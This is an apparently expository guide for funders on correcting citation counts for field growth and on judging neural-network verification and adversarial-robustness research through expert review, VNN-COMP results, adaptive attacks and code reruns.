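Bibliometricians, who study publication statistics, have several ways of making citation counts comparable between fields. Most of these correct for differences in citing habits, but only some also remove the effect of growth. The easiest way to see which ones do is to try them on fields that differ only in how fast they grow.

Suppose two areas each publish 100 papers in year 0. One continues to publish 100 a year, while the other increases its output by 50% a year. In each of the next five years, 4% of an area's new papers cite the average year-0 paper from that area. Every paper has 20 references, all to papers from its own area in the previous five years. As in the earlier model with fixed shares, the average year-0 paper receives 20 citations in the steady area and 79 in the growing one. The two papers are equally good, so a correction that fully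 removes the effect of growth should give them the same score.

| Method | Paper in the level area | Paper in the growing area |
|---|---|---|
| Raw citation count | 20 | 79 |
| Field normalisation, both areas pooled | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Field normalisation, each area separately | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Source normalisation | 1.0 | 3.96 |
| Citation deflator, year 0 as base | 20 | 20 |

### Field normalisation

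*A systematic empirical comparison of different approaches for normalizing citation impact indicators* (Waltman and van Eck, 2013) gives the field-normalised score as c/e, where c is a paper's number of citations and e is the average for its field and year. A score of 1.5 means 50% more citations than that average.

If a database puts both areas in the same field, e is 49.6. The two papers then score 0.40 and 1.60, so the second still scores four times as high as the first. This is likely to happen with AI safety papers because database categories tend to be broad. In Waltman and van Eck's data, the average Web of Science subject category had about 27,500 publications over four years, so a single category could easily include verification, robustness and RLHF.

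Comparing each paper only with others in its own area closes the gap. The average is 20 in the first paper's area and 79 in the second's, so both papers score 1.0. The evaluator doesn't need to know how fast either area grew, because growth raised the counts of the comparison papers too.

However, small reference sets make the scores unstable. Suppose ten verification papers from one year have 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 25 and 100 citations, an average of 20. The paper with 18 citations scores 0.9. If an evaluator found only five of the others, the score would depend on which five. It would be 0.60 compared with the papers that have 4, 8, 12, 25 and 100 citations, and 1.55 compared with those that have 2, 6, 10, 15 and 25. Even the smallest of the 1,334 areas in the most detailed classification that Waltman and van Eck used contained 820 publications over four years. An area with 100 papers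 a year would have about half as many.

Dividing a paper's citations by its area's average also gives the average paper in any area a score of 1.0, even if the area's papers are poor. Bibliometricians had a similar problem when they divided citation counts by journal averages. *Citation score normalized by cited references (CSNCR)* (Bornmann and Haunschild, 2016) explains that this method favours people who publish in journals with few citations, and that it has lost its former importance. A paper with 6 citations in a journal that averages 3 would score 2.0, while one with 40 citations in a journal that averages 40 would score 1.0. A funder can use own-area scores to find standout verification papers, but not to decide whether verification deserves more money than RLHF.

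Some papers, such as a proof that a classifier is robust, belong to two areas. Waltman and van Eck divide the citations of such a paper by the harmonic mean of the two areas' averages. If a paper with 20 citations belonged to both areas in the example, the harmonic mean would be 32 and the paper would score 0.63. It would score 1.0 in the level area alone and 0.25 in the growing area alone, so choosing one area over the other could change its score by a factor of four.

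The choice of classification affects scores in real data too. *Scores of a specific field-normalized indicator calculated with different approaches of field-categorization* (Haunschild, Daniels and Bornmann, 2021) compares six classifications using the same formula. Scores from the journal-based classifications agreed at least moderately with scores from those made by human indexers. But one of the three classifications built from citation links gave scores that differed more from the rest. An evaluator who reports a normalised score should therefore name the classification used.

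For a research group with several papers, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine the scores. Waltman gives an example of five papers with 14, 12, 3, 1 and 0 citations, where the field averages are 21, 4, 2, 5 and 2. Dividing each paper's citations by its field average and then averaging the five scores gives 1.07, slightly above expectation. Dividing the group's 30 citations by the 34 expected gives 0.88, below expectation. Most researchers now seem to prefer the first method. It is also the better choice for a group that works in both a slow and a fast area, because papers from the fast area have the largest expected counts and dominate the result under the second method.

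### Source normalisation

Source normalisation gives each citation less weight the more references the citing paper contains. *Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (2018) describes it as attractive that the evaluator doesn't have to assign papers to fields. In the simplest version, a citation from a paper with r references counts as 1/r. If every citing paper in the example has 20 references, each citation counts as 0.05, so the paper in the level field scores 1.0 and the one in the growing field scores 3.96. The ratio between the two papers is the same as before the correction.

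Only "active" references count towards r, meaning references to papers that the database covers and that appeared within a reference window as long as the citation window. Waltman and van Eck warn that counting every reference would penalise fields that cite a lot of older work. If each paper in the level area also had 20 references to papers more than five years old, and the evaluator counted them, the level paper's score would fall to 0.5.

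Waltman and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, this kind of correction works for SNIP (source normalized impact per paper), a journal indicator in the Scopus database. They assume that papers cite only their own field, that the field publishes the same number of papers every year, and that every journal has at least one paper with an active reference.

In the proof, each citing paper contributes one point, divided equally among its active references, so each of r references receives 1/r of a point. Let M₂ be the number of papers that a field publishes in the year of analysis, and M₁ the number it published in the previous three years. The M₂ new papers contribute M₂ points to the M₁ older papers, an average of M₂/M₁ each. SNIP multiplies this by three, so the average score is 3M₂/M₁.

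If a field's output is stable, M₁ is exactly three times M₂ and the average is 1, however long the reference lists are. The average rises to 1.21 if output grows by 10% a year, and to 2.13 if it grows by 50%. Waltman and colleagues point out that scores remain comparable between fields that grow at the same rate, but this doesn't help much when comparing verification with RLHF, because they grow at different rates.

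For a five-year window, the formula becomes 5M₂/M₁, which gives 2.88 for the growing area. This is lower than 3.96 because it averages over all the papers that can be cited in a single year, and most of those are recent, so the area has grown little since they appeared. The score of 3.96 is based on the year-0 papers over all five years of growth.

*Citation impacts revisited* (Zitt and Cointet, 2013) shows that an area's average citation count is the product of its growth, its citation balance (the citations it receives divided by the references it gives) and the number of references per citing paper. For the growing area in the example, the product is 3.96 × 1 × 20, or 79. Source normalisation removes the 20 but leaves growth and citation balance in the score. Zitt and Cointet see this as a strength, because analysts can use the remaining differences to study which fields are expanding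 and which supply ideas to others, but it is a serious limitation for an evaluator who wants to remove the growth advantage.

In about a decade of Web of Science data, growth mattered much less than balance. After source normalisation, the variance due to balance was about 14 times the variance due to growth across broad disciplines, and about 8 times across the database's subject categories. The smaller ratio for narrower categories suggests that growth may matter more in areas as small as verification, but Zitt and Cointet didn't test any that narrow. They also found that faster-growing fields tended to have a less favourable balance, as they had expected, because young fields take many of their ideas from older ones. A new area's growth may therefore help its parent fields as well as its own early papers.

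Bornmann and Haunschild propose dividing a paper's citations by the average number of references in papers from its field and year. In the example, this also gives 1.0 and 3.96. They find it convenient that the average doesn't change after the paper comes out, but this also means it can't reflect later growth.

A citation from a paper with very few active references can distort a source-normalised score. A short workshop paper with two active references would give each of them half a point, as much as ten ordinary papers in the example combined. For this reason, Waltman and colleagues ignore citations from trade journals and from journals where fewer than 20% of papers have an active reference.

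Researchers disagree about whether source or field normalisation is better. Waltman and van Eck found that two of three source-normalised versions generally outperformed field normalisation with Web of Science categories, though the simple version described above did poorly. According to Waltman's review, other studies reached the opposite conclusion, and each side has criticised the other's methods. Many of these comparisons judge a method by how similar it makes citation counts in different fields. Zitt and Cointet argue that this is the wrong test for source normalisation, which isn't meant to remove every difference between fields.

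### The citation deflator

A citation deflator divides the citations received in each year by the number of papers published that year, much as economists use a price index to correct for inflation. In *The Memory of Science*, Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016) multiply each year's citations by n(base)/n(t), where n(t) is the area's output in that year and n(base) is its output in a chosen base year.

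In the growing area, the average year-0 paper receives 6 citations in year 1, when the area publishes 150 papers. Scaled to year 0's output of 100 papers, these count as 6 × 100/150, or 4. The 9 citations in year 2, when output is 225, also count as 4, as do each later year's citations. The corrected total is 20, the same as in the level area.

The base must be the year the paper appeared. With year 5 as the base, the growing area's paper would have a deflated total of 152 and the level area's paper would still have 20, so the correction would make the gap larger. Pan and colleagues used 2010 for everyone, which was reasonable because they were comparing researchers of different ages within the same discipline. A funder who copied this choice to compare areas would get a badly misleading answer.

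Their data show why such comparisons over time need a correction. They analysed 32.6 million publications from 1965 to 2012, with about 838 million references. The number of publications grew by about 4% a year and the average reference list by 1.8%, so the total number of references doubled about every 12 years. Counting each paper's citations over the same number of years doesn't solve the problem. Five years after publication, the top 1% of papers from 1965 had more than about 50 citations, while the top 1% from 2000 had more than 100.

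Pan and colleagues also deflated the citations of 551 biologists and physicists. This raised their total citations by 31% on average and their h-indices by 8%, and the researchers who had started their careers earliest gained the most.

The deflator uses only the number of papers, so it doesn't correct for longer reference lists. An evaluator can correct for both the growth in papers and the longer reference lists by giving each citation a weight of 1/r and then deflating the weighted citations. In the example, this gives 1.0 for both papers.

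The main practical difficulty is getting the yearly counts. Pan and colleagues used the database's own disciplines, and they acknowledge that counts for an arbitrary field aren't straightforward to find. They ask the owners of citation databases to provide a search tool for this purpose. An evaluator of verification research would have to make the count described earlier.

Papers also get citations from outside their area, and these should be deflated by the citing area's output. Suppose that 1% of the growing area's papers also cite the level area's paper each year, adding about 20 citations and bringing its total to 40. Deflating all of them by the level area's output would leave the total at 40. Deflating each citation by the citing area's output reduces the extra citations to 5 and the total to 25. An evaluator who adjusts only for verification's output would therefore miss any growth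 advantage that a verification paper gets from machine learning citations.

### Percentiles and hand-picked comparison papers

Growth and skewed counts are separate problems. Even if two areas grow at the same rate, a few very highly cited papers can make the average citation count meaningless as a standard for ordinary papers. In 2010, *Acta Crystallographica Section A* had the highest SNIP of any journal of reasonable size, at 35.5, compared with 13.4 for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Waltman and colleagues explain that a single very highly cited publication can raise a journal's score this much.

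Adjusting citation counts for growth doesn't remove their skew. *Unraveling the dynamics of growth, aging and inflation for citations* (2017) adjusted the counts of six sets of physics articles for changes in the number of articles published, and the mean was still 1.7 to 2.1 times the median in every set.

Percentiles deal with the skew by using a paper's rank instead of its count. Bornmann and Haunschild calculate the percentile as (i − 0.5)/n × 100, where n is the number of papers in the set and i is the paper's position. The verification paper with 18 citations is eighth of ten, counting from the least cited, which puts it at the 75th percentile. If the top paper had 1,100 citations instead of 100, the verification paper's field-normalised score would fall from 0.9 to 0.15, but its percentile would not change.

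Percentiles remove the effect of growth only if each area is ranked separately. Suppose each of ten papers from a faster-growing area has 3.96 times as many citations as the paper of the same rank among the ten verification papers. The eighth paper in each group is at the 75th percentile in its own area, and the one from the faster-growing area has 71 citations. In a combined ranking of all 20 papers, the eighth verification paper drops to about the 48th percentile and the other rises to about the 83rd.

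But percentiles hide how far ahead a paper is. The most cited of ten papers is at the 95th percentile whether it has 26 citations or 26,000. Some evaluators count only papers in the top 10% of their field, which hides even more. Ties complicate this count, as Waltman describes. If eight of 100 papers have more than 50 citations and another five have exactly 50, the top group must contain either eight papers or thirteen.

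In a small area, an evaluator can also compare a paper with a few similar ones that an expert has picked by hand. According to Waltman, the bibliometrician Kostoff and a colleague argue that this is the only meaningful kind of normalisation. Colliander has proposed selecting the similar papers automatically, based on shared references and terms.

Hand-picking papers corrects for growth if they all cover the same topic and were published around the same time, but it corrects for skew only if the evaluator uses ranks or medians. In the earlier example of two five-paper sets, the averages were 29.8 and 11.6, while the medians were 12 and 10. The paper with 18 citations is above the median of both sets.

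Anyone who wants a paper to look good can also pick weak papers to compare it with. An expert should therefore choose the comparison papers before looking at any citation counts, ideally without knowing which paper is being evaluated.

### Correcting the funder's comparison

A full test would compare a real verification paper with a real RLHF paper from the same year, but that needs yearly counts for verification. We can still apply real growth figures to the funder's two imaginary papers from 2022. Suppose the RLHF paper's 900 citations were spread over 2022 to 2025 as 10, 90, 300 and 500, and the verification paper's 60 as 6, 12, 18 and 24.

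The result for the RLHF paper depends heavily on whose output the funder uses to correct for growth. The table uses the yearly arXiv counts from *A genealogy of AI safety* and the average growth of the three big machine-learning conferences, about 29% a year between 2019 and 2025.

| Source of the RLHF paper's citations | Deflated total, with 2022 as base |
|---|---|
| RLHF papers on arXiv | 49 |
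| All AI safety papers on arXiv | 168 |
| Papers at the three conferences | 496 |

If verification output stayed constant and all the verification paper's citations came from verification research, its corrected total is still 60. If they came from machine learning in general, the total falls to 37. The RLHF paper led by 15 to 1 before the correction. Afterwards, it could lead by as much as 13 to 1 (496 to 37) or be slightly behind (49 to 60).

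The funder can narrow this range by checking which fields the citations come from. Sampling 50 of the papers that cite each paper would probably be enough to roughly estimate each field's share. If half of the RLHF paper's citations each year came from RLHF research and half from general machine learning, its deflated total would be about 272.

Counting errors in the base year can also change which paper ranks higher. The arXiv search probably missed some early RLHF papers, so its count of 43 for 2022 may be too low. If the true number was 86 and the later counts were right, the lowest total in the table would rise from 49 to 88, and the RLHF paper would again be ahead of the verification paper.

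The funder can avoid these problems by looking up the citation counts of the 43 papers from 2022. If the RLHF paper is 24th from the bottom, it is at about the 55th percentile. A verification paper at the 75th percentile of its own area would rank higher among its peers, despite having far fewer citations.

### Recommended steps and warning signs

A funder comparing two papers from different areas can work in this order:

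1. Take both papers' yearly citation counts from the same database on the same day, and use citation windows of the same length.
2. Ask an expert in each area to choose 20 to 50 papers from the same area and year without looking at their counts, then calculate each paper's percentile.
3. Sort a sample of the citing papers by area, and deflate the citations using each plausible source of yearly counts, with the year of publication as the base.
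4. If reference lists differ a lot between the citing areas, repeat the third step with each citation weighted by 1/r.

Percentiles come before deflation because they don't require yearly counts and aren't distorted by a single famous paper. The funder shouldn't deflate a score that already compares a paper with its own area, because doing so would correct for growth twice. In the example, the score of the growing area's paper would fall from 1.0 to 0.25.

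The funder should report the raw ratio, both percentiles, and the lowest and highest ratios after deflation. For the two imaginary papers, these are a raw lead of 15 to 1 for the RLHF paper, percentiles of 55 and 75, and a deflated ratio between 0.8 and 13. Because that range includes 1, the citations can't show which paper had more influence relative to the size of its area. A range of 5 to 8 would be much stronger evidence that the RLHF paper had more influence, though not necessarily that it was better.

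One warning sign is a score that can fall when a paper receives another citation, as it could in the original version of SNIP. Waltman and colleagues describe a journal whose score would drop from 4 to 3.12 after one more citation, because the citing paper had 100 active references. They revised the formula so that an extra citation always raises the score.

The funder can also check the correction by applying it to about twenty ordinary papers from each area. If the papers from the fast-growing area still score several times as high as the others, the correction may have missed much of the growth, or the areas may differ in some other way. If they score far lower, the funder may have corrected for growth twice or used a deflator that is too narrow.

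The funder should repeat the calculation without the most cited comparison paper, and again without the citations from the busiest year. If either change reverses the order of the two papers, the corrected scores are too fragile to use in a decision.

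## Assessing verification and robustness work without relying on citations

Even a perfectly corrected citation count can't show whether a proof is sound or a defence works. To find out, someone has to read the paper and preferably run its code. Experts in the area are the obvious people to ask, but they have biases too, and in computing those biases may favour verification.

### Expert review

The best evidence comes from Britain's 2014 research assessment, which helped determine universities' funding. Its computing panel graded research from 1* (nationally recognised) to 4* (world-leading) and gave about 22% of papers the top grade. The share was over 30% in the more theoretical areas and often below 15% in applied areas. The organisers destroyed the grades of individual papers, but the distribution for each area is public.

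Dix, who had sat on the panel, compared these distributions with those predicted from citations. Areas such as logic and algorithms received two to three times as many top grades as predicted. Applied and human-centred areas received a third to two thirds of the predicted number, and AI and computer vision came close to the prediction.

He ran seven analyses. Two used Scopus counts, one for all years and one for only 2008–2011, because most later papers had few citations yet. Four used Google Scholar counts for the same two periods, treating papers with no recorded citations as either missing data or zeros. In these six, he divided each year's papers into quarters by citation count, to compare papers only with others of the same age. The seventh used normalised citations, ranking each 2008–2011 paper against papers worldwide in its sub-area. All seven produced the same overall pattern, though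 the size of the gap varied.

The experts may have corrected a bias in the citations, since formal papers may attract few citations for reasons unrelated to quality, and panel members who understood the proofs may have given them the grades they deserved. But different citing habits don't seem to explain the whole gap, because it should then have disappeared in the normalised analysis, and it didn't. Dix says that a paper in the top 1% of its area worldwide could be up to ten times more likely to get a 4* in one area than in another. He must have inferred this from the totals for each area, since he had no grades for individual papers.

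Dix thinks that the experts favoured formal work. The areas that did well are the ones many computer scientists consider most valuable, and the panel's procedure corrected for differences between individual experts but not for preferences they shared. In *Evaluating research assessment*, Dix (2016) even suggests that human judgement may be uniformly worse than metrics.

However, his argument depends on citations being a valid measure of quality for large enough groups of papers, which a verification researcher would dispute. Normalised scores also don't show any difference in average quality between areas, which expert grades could reflect. Still, a tenfold difference is hard to explain by quality alone, so the experts probably did favour formal work to some extent.

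It is unclear whether the same thing happened in the 2021 assessment. *REF 2021 Value for Money Metrics* (Dix, 2025) compares universities by the quality of their computing research per pound of income, but doesn't compare areas of computing.

Expert grades and citation counts seem to match much better within a research area than across areas. In *REF Redux 3*, a blog post about the 2014 results, Dix reports that 53.3% of all 4* papers were in the top quarter by Scopus citations. The match disappears when he compares areas, so he thinks it is probably very strong within each one. A funder can therefore put more trust in a verification expert's ranking of ten verification papers than in a panel's view that verification deserves higher grades than RLHF. Neural-network verification lies between formal methods and AI, so its grades may also depend on which community the reviewers come from.

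If the funder has to compare areas anyway, it can check whether one group of reviewers is more generous. Suppose three verification experts give their applicants an average of 7.5 out of 10, and three RLHF experts give theirs 6.5. The funder could ask all six to score the same five papers on a subject both groups know, such as adversarial examples. If the verification experts also average a point higher on those papers, generosity could explain the whole gap. Five papers give only a rough estimate, but that is better than assuming both groups use the scale the same way.

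### What a verification paper proves

Reviewers have less room for personal preference when they answer factual questions. With a verification paper, they should start with the exact property it proves, because a title can make the property sound much broader than it is. Ladner and colleagues describe good examples among the benchmarks of VNN-COMP, the yearly neural-network verification competition. One is about robustness to camera movement, but covers only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another is partly about recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The proofs cover a small classifier with 128 hidden units, but not the language model that converts each sentence into the numbers the classifier receives.

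The assumptions matter just as much. One drone-control benchmark replaces the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate it, so a proof about this system doesn't automatically apply to a real drone. Many methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Close to the boundary between two answers, rounding can decide whether a counterexample is valid, and the organisers tightened their rules on this in 2026.

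Reviewers should judge a system's size by more than its parameter count. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its test cases let only one pixel change. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as chatbots, have fewer than 80,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of images correctly. A paper that verified a much larger transformer against changes to the whole input would be a bigger advance than its parameter count alone suggests.

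Computing time can affect which of two networks looks safer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that no allowed change alters the answer. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, tested two image classifiers of different widths, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% and the wider one 60.3%. But the tool reached the limit without an answer on 6.6% of images for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. If all of those images were safe, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, putting the wider network ahead. A paper that reports certified accuracy should also report the time limit and the share of cases left undecided.

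Finally, someone other than the authors should run the tool. This has become easier because the VNN-COMP organisers have published their evaluation platform. Anyone with a suitable server can use it to run a tool the same way as in the competition.

### Results in the verification competition

The VNN-COMP organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each test case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for correctly proving the property or finding a valid counterexample, nothing if it can't decide, and −150 for a wrong answer, so one mistake cancels out 15 correct answers. On each benchmark, the best tool's total is scaled to 100 and the others in proportion.

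The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 test cases. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that one of the organisers entered as a baseline.

| Tool | Place | Score out of 2,400 | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
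| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The share of cases a paper claims to have "solved" can hide how many were proofs and how many came from a single benchmark. SuperSimple solved 46% of the cases, but it found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner and only 27% as many proofs. A counterexample takes only one bad input, so an evaluator of a verification method should look mainly at the proofs. Nearly a third of the cases also come from one benchmark, the one with the 128-unit classifiers. That benchmark could easily dominate a plain percentage, though it doesn't dominate the competition scores, which scale each benchmark to 100.

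The proofs also need some caution, because the competition doesn't check them directly. A tool that wrongly claims a proof loses points if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually. One entrant, SobolBox, reported that 204 properties held, although its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". An evaluator can test for false proofs with two of the competition's benchmarks. One has 50 cases in which the property is known to hold and 50 in which it is known not to. The other, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples.

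The choice of benchmarks may help some teams. Participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count in the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24. Benchmark choice is unlikely to explain that team's lead, because its tool also won the extended track with the maximum score. But a new method might do badly because nobody has proposed the kind of problem it was designed for.

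A low rank can also have a trivial cause. Agate, an early prototype, came last with a score of 0 and 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Its developer attributes this partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which he has since fixed. The result is therefore a poor guide to the underlying method, although it fairly describes how the software performed that day.

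Vibecheck shows how little citations may reveal about a tool. It came second in the competition, but someone searching for highly cited work would probably miss it, because the competition report refers readers to a blog post and a code repository instead of a research paper. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and say it combines several existing techniques with a solver that is "maybe new". Its ranking is good evidence that it is useful, but reviewers would still have to decide how much of it is new research.

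Scores from different years are hard to compare because the benchmarks change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists 16 main benchmarks for that year, eight fewer than in 2026. To measure progress, an evaluator should run the old and new versions of a tool on the same cases with the same time limit.

### Testing a robustness claim

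To judge a claim of robustness, reviewers need to know what the attacker can change, by how much, and whether the attacker knows how the defence works. Suppose a defence blurs each image before classifying it. An attacker who doesn't know this may fail, while one who does can search for changes that still fool the classifier after blurring. Testing against only the first attacker gives little reason to trust the defence once the method is public.

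The strength of the attack matters too. A common attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to the input in whichever direction most increases the model's error. It can stop at a poor result, so careful testers restart it from many different points. The vision-transformer benchmark excludes images for which an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found adversarial examples. Failing to find an adversarial example this way doesn't prove that none exists. SoundnessBench deliberately includes counterexamples that this kind of attack has difficulty finding, and a defence can accidentally make its own weaknesses just as hard to find.

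An evaluator should therefore look for tests by people who tried to break the defence. Suppose a paper reports 70% accuracy under attack. An outside group measures 66% with a standard set of attacks, then 12% with an attack designed for this defence. The evaluator should use the 12% figure, provided the attack stays within the limits the paper set. If the paper claimed protection against changes of up to 2 steps in pixel value, an attack that makes changes of 8 steps doesn't disprove that claim.

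Verification can set a limit on how far a network's accuracy could fall under attack. For one of the networks that Kaulen tested, an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8. The network classified 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, and the verification tool proved 35.5% safe and ran out of time on 1.3%. If the proofs are sound, the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack of that size is between 35.5% and 36.8%, and reviewers can know this without waiting for better attacks. Many defences have no such proof, so reviewers have to judge them by how well they withstand attacks.

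A defence's survival is impressive only if people have tried to break it. A defence from 2022 that five independent groups have attacked without success is much better supported than one that nobody has tested. Searching the citing papers for attacks will usually show whether a defence has been tested. Researchers have had hardly any time to attack a defence published this year, so the funder may have to pay for a test.

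A defence can also be highly cited because someone broke it. Later researchers may cite it as a warning or use it as a standard target for new attacks. In *REF Redux 3*, Dix says that widely cited wrong papers are rare and that he doesn't recall any among those he assessed. But he was assessing computing in general, and robustness researchers routinely publish attacks on one another's defences.

An evaluator can check how a paper has been used by reading the passages that cite it. Suppose a paper proposing a defence has 200 citations, and a random sample of 40 includes 24 that describe the defence as broken, 10 that only list the paper as related work and 6 that build on it. That suggests about 30 of the 200 build on it. The paper shouldn't get credit for protecting anything, but it may still deserve credit if the defence's failure taught people how to test defences properly.

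### Working code and outside checks

Citations seem to be a poor guide to code quality in AI safety. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* examined 31 safety benchmarks for language models, published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the code, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging, and the study used the better result. Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes, and only 16% had a flawless installation guide.

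Benchmarks with code that ran received significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004). But neither citations nor GitHub stars, which users give to code repositories they like, were significantly correlated with measures of code quality. A benchmark's citation count was much more strongly correlated with the h-index of its most prominent author (0.73). People may adopt benchmarks because their authors are famous, or prominent researchers may make better ones, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

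The study covered only 27 public repositories, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation with code quality. Its quality measures also come largely from automatic checks of coding style and complexity, and tidy code can still measure the wrong thing. But stars too were correlated with how often people had cited the authors, which is a good reason not to use them as an independent check on citations.

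An update to a software library broke some benchmarks, and the two testers repaired them in different ways. Two papers could therefore report results on the same benchmark despite having run different code. Anyone who reruns a safety paper's code should record every change they had to make and check whether the main result depends on it.

Papers rarely seem to come with outside checks of this sort. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, audit or attack by outsiders that tested its main claim. The sample is tiny, with four papers on RLHF, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness, and Navaie classified them all himself. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0% to 27.8% and doesn't allow for classification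 mistakes. A larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders is under way.

The pilot also looked for the checks in the papers. Most replications come out after the original paper, so it can't cite them, and the result therefore doesn't show that nobody ever checked these ten claims. It does suggest that a funder shouldn't expect to find an outside check in the paper and will have to search later work or arrange one. For verification tools, VNN-COMP already does some of this checking every year.

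### Use in practice

Use of a method in other people's own work is often better evidence of its value than a citation. At least three other tools in the 2026 competition, including Vibecheck and SuperSimple, use techniques from the research behind α,β-CROWN. Their developers had good reason to choose carefully, because a faulty technique would have lost them points.

It is hard to say which paper deserves credit for a verification tool's results. α,β-CROWN combines methods from at least seven papers, and someone who uses a tool built on it may never learn which ones. An evaluator can ask the developers which method they would miss most, or run the tool with that method switched off. If the tool then proves 900 properties instead of 1,000, the method adds about 100, although it might have added fewer if the developers had used a substitute.

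Adoption can also last much longer than a normal citation window. The competition still uses ten properties from a 2017 paper on networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. A funder who looked only at the first two or three years would have missed most of that use.

Standards take even longer. VNN-COMP has used a common format for stating properties, VNN-LIB, since its second year. The first version had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own software to read it, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. A version that fixes this appeared only in 2026. Such work helps everyone in the area, but a standard usually has many contributors and needn't cite the research it draws on. Meeting minutes and a document's change history can show who contributed what.

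Certification is the slowest test and perhaps the most demanding. Navaie notes that the design target for catastrophic failures in aviation is below one in a billion flight hours, and a proof about a neural network could be only part of the case for meeting it. Collins Aerospace contributed networks to VNN-COMP that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, partly to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry closer together. That shows industrial interest, but not that a regulator has approved a system because of a VNN-COMP tool.

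Dix quotes a mechanical engineer who told him that "applied work doesn't gather citations, it builds bridges". Because much certification work is confidential, the best evidence may be a letter from an engineer who used the method. The letter should name the version of the tool, the decision it affected and what the engineers would have done without it. Researchers with industrial contacts can get such letters more easily, so a funder should count a good letter in a paper's favour without penalising papers that lack one. For a paper less than about five years old, a lack of certified use means very little.

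### A one-page assessment

The funder can now assess the imaginary 2022 verification paper on image classifiers. The results below are invented, but a funder could collect similar ones in a few weeks.

| Evidence | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected citations | 60 citations, 75th percentile among verification papers from 2022 | Well cited for its area, but no basis for ranking it against RLHF |
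| Expert reading | Scores of 8, 8 and 5 out of 10; all three reviewers accept the proof | Sound, but the third reviewer considers it a small advance |
| Property and assumptions | Each pixel value may change by up to 2; the proof assumes exact arithmetic | Narrow and clearly stated |
| Rerun by an outside engineer | Proves 112 of 200 cases in 100 seconds each; the paper reports 120, and the best older tool proves 80 | Most of the claimed improvement holds up |
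| Cases with known counterexamples | 2 false proofs in 50 cases | Serious until someone finds the cause |
| Use | Two other tools have adopted the method | A good sign for a paper of this age |

The experts accept the proof, but the tool has claimed to prove two false statements. Averaging all the evidence would still give a good result and hide the most important problem. The funder should find out why the two results disagree, so it pays one reviewer for two days to trace the false proofs.

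The reviewer finds that the theorem is correct but the code ignores rounding errors. The group adds a safety margin, after which the tool makes no false claims on the 50 cases and proves 104 of the original 200. It now beats the older tool by 24 cases, compared with the 40 the paper claimed. The funder can reasonably support the group's next project and ask it to include rounding in its proofs. If the mistake had been in the theorem, the funder should have rejected the paper's main claim, whatever its citations or average score.

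Other disagreements need different checks:

- If a paper has many citations but poor test results, read a sample of the passages that cite it. People may be using it as a target or an easy comparison.
- If the tests go well but there are few citations, trust the tests. Ask an expert from a neighbouring area whether they had heard of the work, since it may simply be unknown there.
- If the reviewers like a paper but its code won't run, give the authors a fixed period, such as two weeks, to supply a working version.
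- If the reviewers disagree, ask each of them to name a fact that would change their mind. When the third reviewer calls the advance small, for instance, the comparison with the older tool is directly relevant.

When the funder can't settle a disagreement before the deadline, it should write down the open question and, if the idea looks promising, offer a small grant to answer it. The funder can assess a robustness paper the same way, using an attack designed for the paper's defence instead of the cases with known counterexamples.
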